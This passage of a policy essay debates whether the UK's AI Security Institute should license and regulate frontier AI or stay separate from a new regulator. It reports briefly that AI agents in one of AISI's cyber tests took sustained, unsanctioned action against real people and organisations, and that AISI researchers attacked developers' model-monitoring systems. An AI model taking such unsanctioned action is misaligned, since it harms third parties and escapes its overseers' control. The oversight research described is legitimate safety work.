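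*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes making AISI a regulator that licenses the training of large models, the data centres that could train them and the applications built on them. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), by a Labour supporter of an international ban on superintelligence, also favours AISI for the role because of its technical expertise. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single regulator that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions.

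In *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed keeping AISI out of enforcement and leaving ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. According to SCL, the separate regulator it also proposed could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee's report, so a response would be due by 18 January 2027.

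One reason to keep AISI separate is candour. Companies currently let it do some intrusive work. Its researchers have attacked the internal systems that leading developers use to monitor their own models, and have published early lessons. A developer might be less willing to reveal a weak monitor to a body that could fine it.

That advantage shrinks as the link to the regulator gets stronger. If AISI's findings oblige a regulator to act, a company that confides in AISI is in effect confiding in the regulator. If AISI promised to keep research collaborations confidential and pass on only formal assessments, companies would try to have every awkward test classed as research. The bill should make AISI pass on any result above the severity threshold, however AISI obtained it. Companies could still speak freely about results below the threshold, where much of the useful work on safeguards happens.

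The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI would lose its standing as an independent technical body if it became a regulator. It is plausible that companies, which were among those consulted on the paper, would trust it less, but the public might feel differently. People trust the medicines regulator partly because it can refuse to approve a drug, and they may have little patience with an institute that finds a danger and can only publish its findings.

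A better reason for separation is that a regulator has an interest in defending its past decisions. If AISI had licensed Astra at the beginning of September and then obtained the 29.2% result, publishing it would have raised the question of why AISI had approved the model. The OBR was created to solve a similar problem. Medicines regulators do withdraw drugs they have approved, so this conflict of interest can be managed, but it's easier to avoid it when designing a new institution.

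In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It deserves credit for reporting this, and it has since changed its test security. But if AISI were the regulator, it would have to decide whether to penalise itself. A separate regulator could investigate AISI as it would any developer.

The argument about scientific staff is less convincing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AISI's work depends on its access to talent, which needs protection. Researchers who joined to study AI models may not want to spend their time on licence applications, and some would leave. But leaving licensing to a separate regulator wouldn't spare them all legal work, because a regulator in a dispute with OpenAI would need AISI's testers as witnesses.

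Supporters of a single body are right that scarce expertise is a problem. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to build up existing regulators' capabilities. A new regulator that could not understand AISI's findings would either accept them without question, which would give AISI the veto in practice, or depend on developers' engineers. It would need its own technical staff, perhaps with some on loan from AISI, and the right to make AISI explain its results.

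ControlAI's version would make the shortage worse. It would require a licence for any data centre capable of more than 10^17 calculations a second, a speed that about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach. A data centre running at that speed would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 calculations at which ControlAI would require a licence to train a model. The regulator would have to supervise many small operators who could not build a frontier model in any useful time, although a low limit would make it harder for a developer to split a training run between sites. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. AISI's directors say companies already use AI to build their next models, so the new body would start out in an enforcement dispute with the leading developers.

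Speed and leverage are good reasons to have a regulator, but they don't require AISI to be that regulator. A developer that fears a suspension has the same reason to cooperate whether the order comes from AISI or a separate body. Passing a finding to the regulator takes a day if the law sets a deadline. The greater danger is that each body assumes the other is dealing with the problem. The bill should make AISI state in every report whether the result requires a decision, and make the regulator publish the date it received the report.

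Some of the Tony Blair Institute's other reasoning is out of date. Its 2024 paper said that current frontier systems posed limited cyber and biological risks, and its contributors disagreed about whether Britain needed a new regulator soon or could wait for a later bill. Since then, OpenAI has judged that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This weakens the case for waiting, but not for keeping AISI out of enforcement.

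A new regulator would still take time to build. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its first main duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025, even though it gave the work to Ofcom, an established regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's paper mentions giving ministers interim powers, which a bill could grant while the new regulator hired staff. A minister who received a serious finding from AISI would have 14 days to order another test, restrict the model or tell Parliament why neither was necessary. Ministers might be lenient with an American company during trade talks, so these powers should expire on a fixed date, whether or not the regulator is ready.
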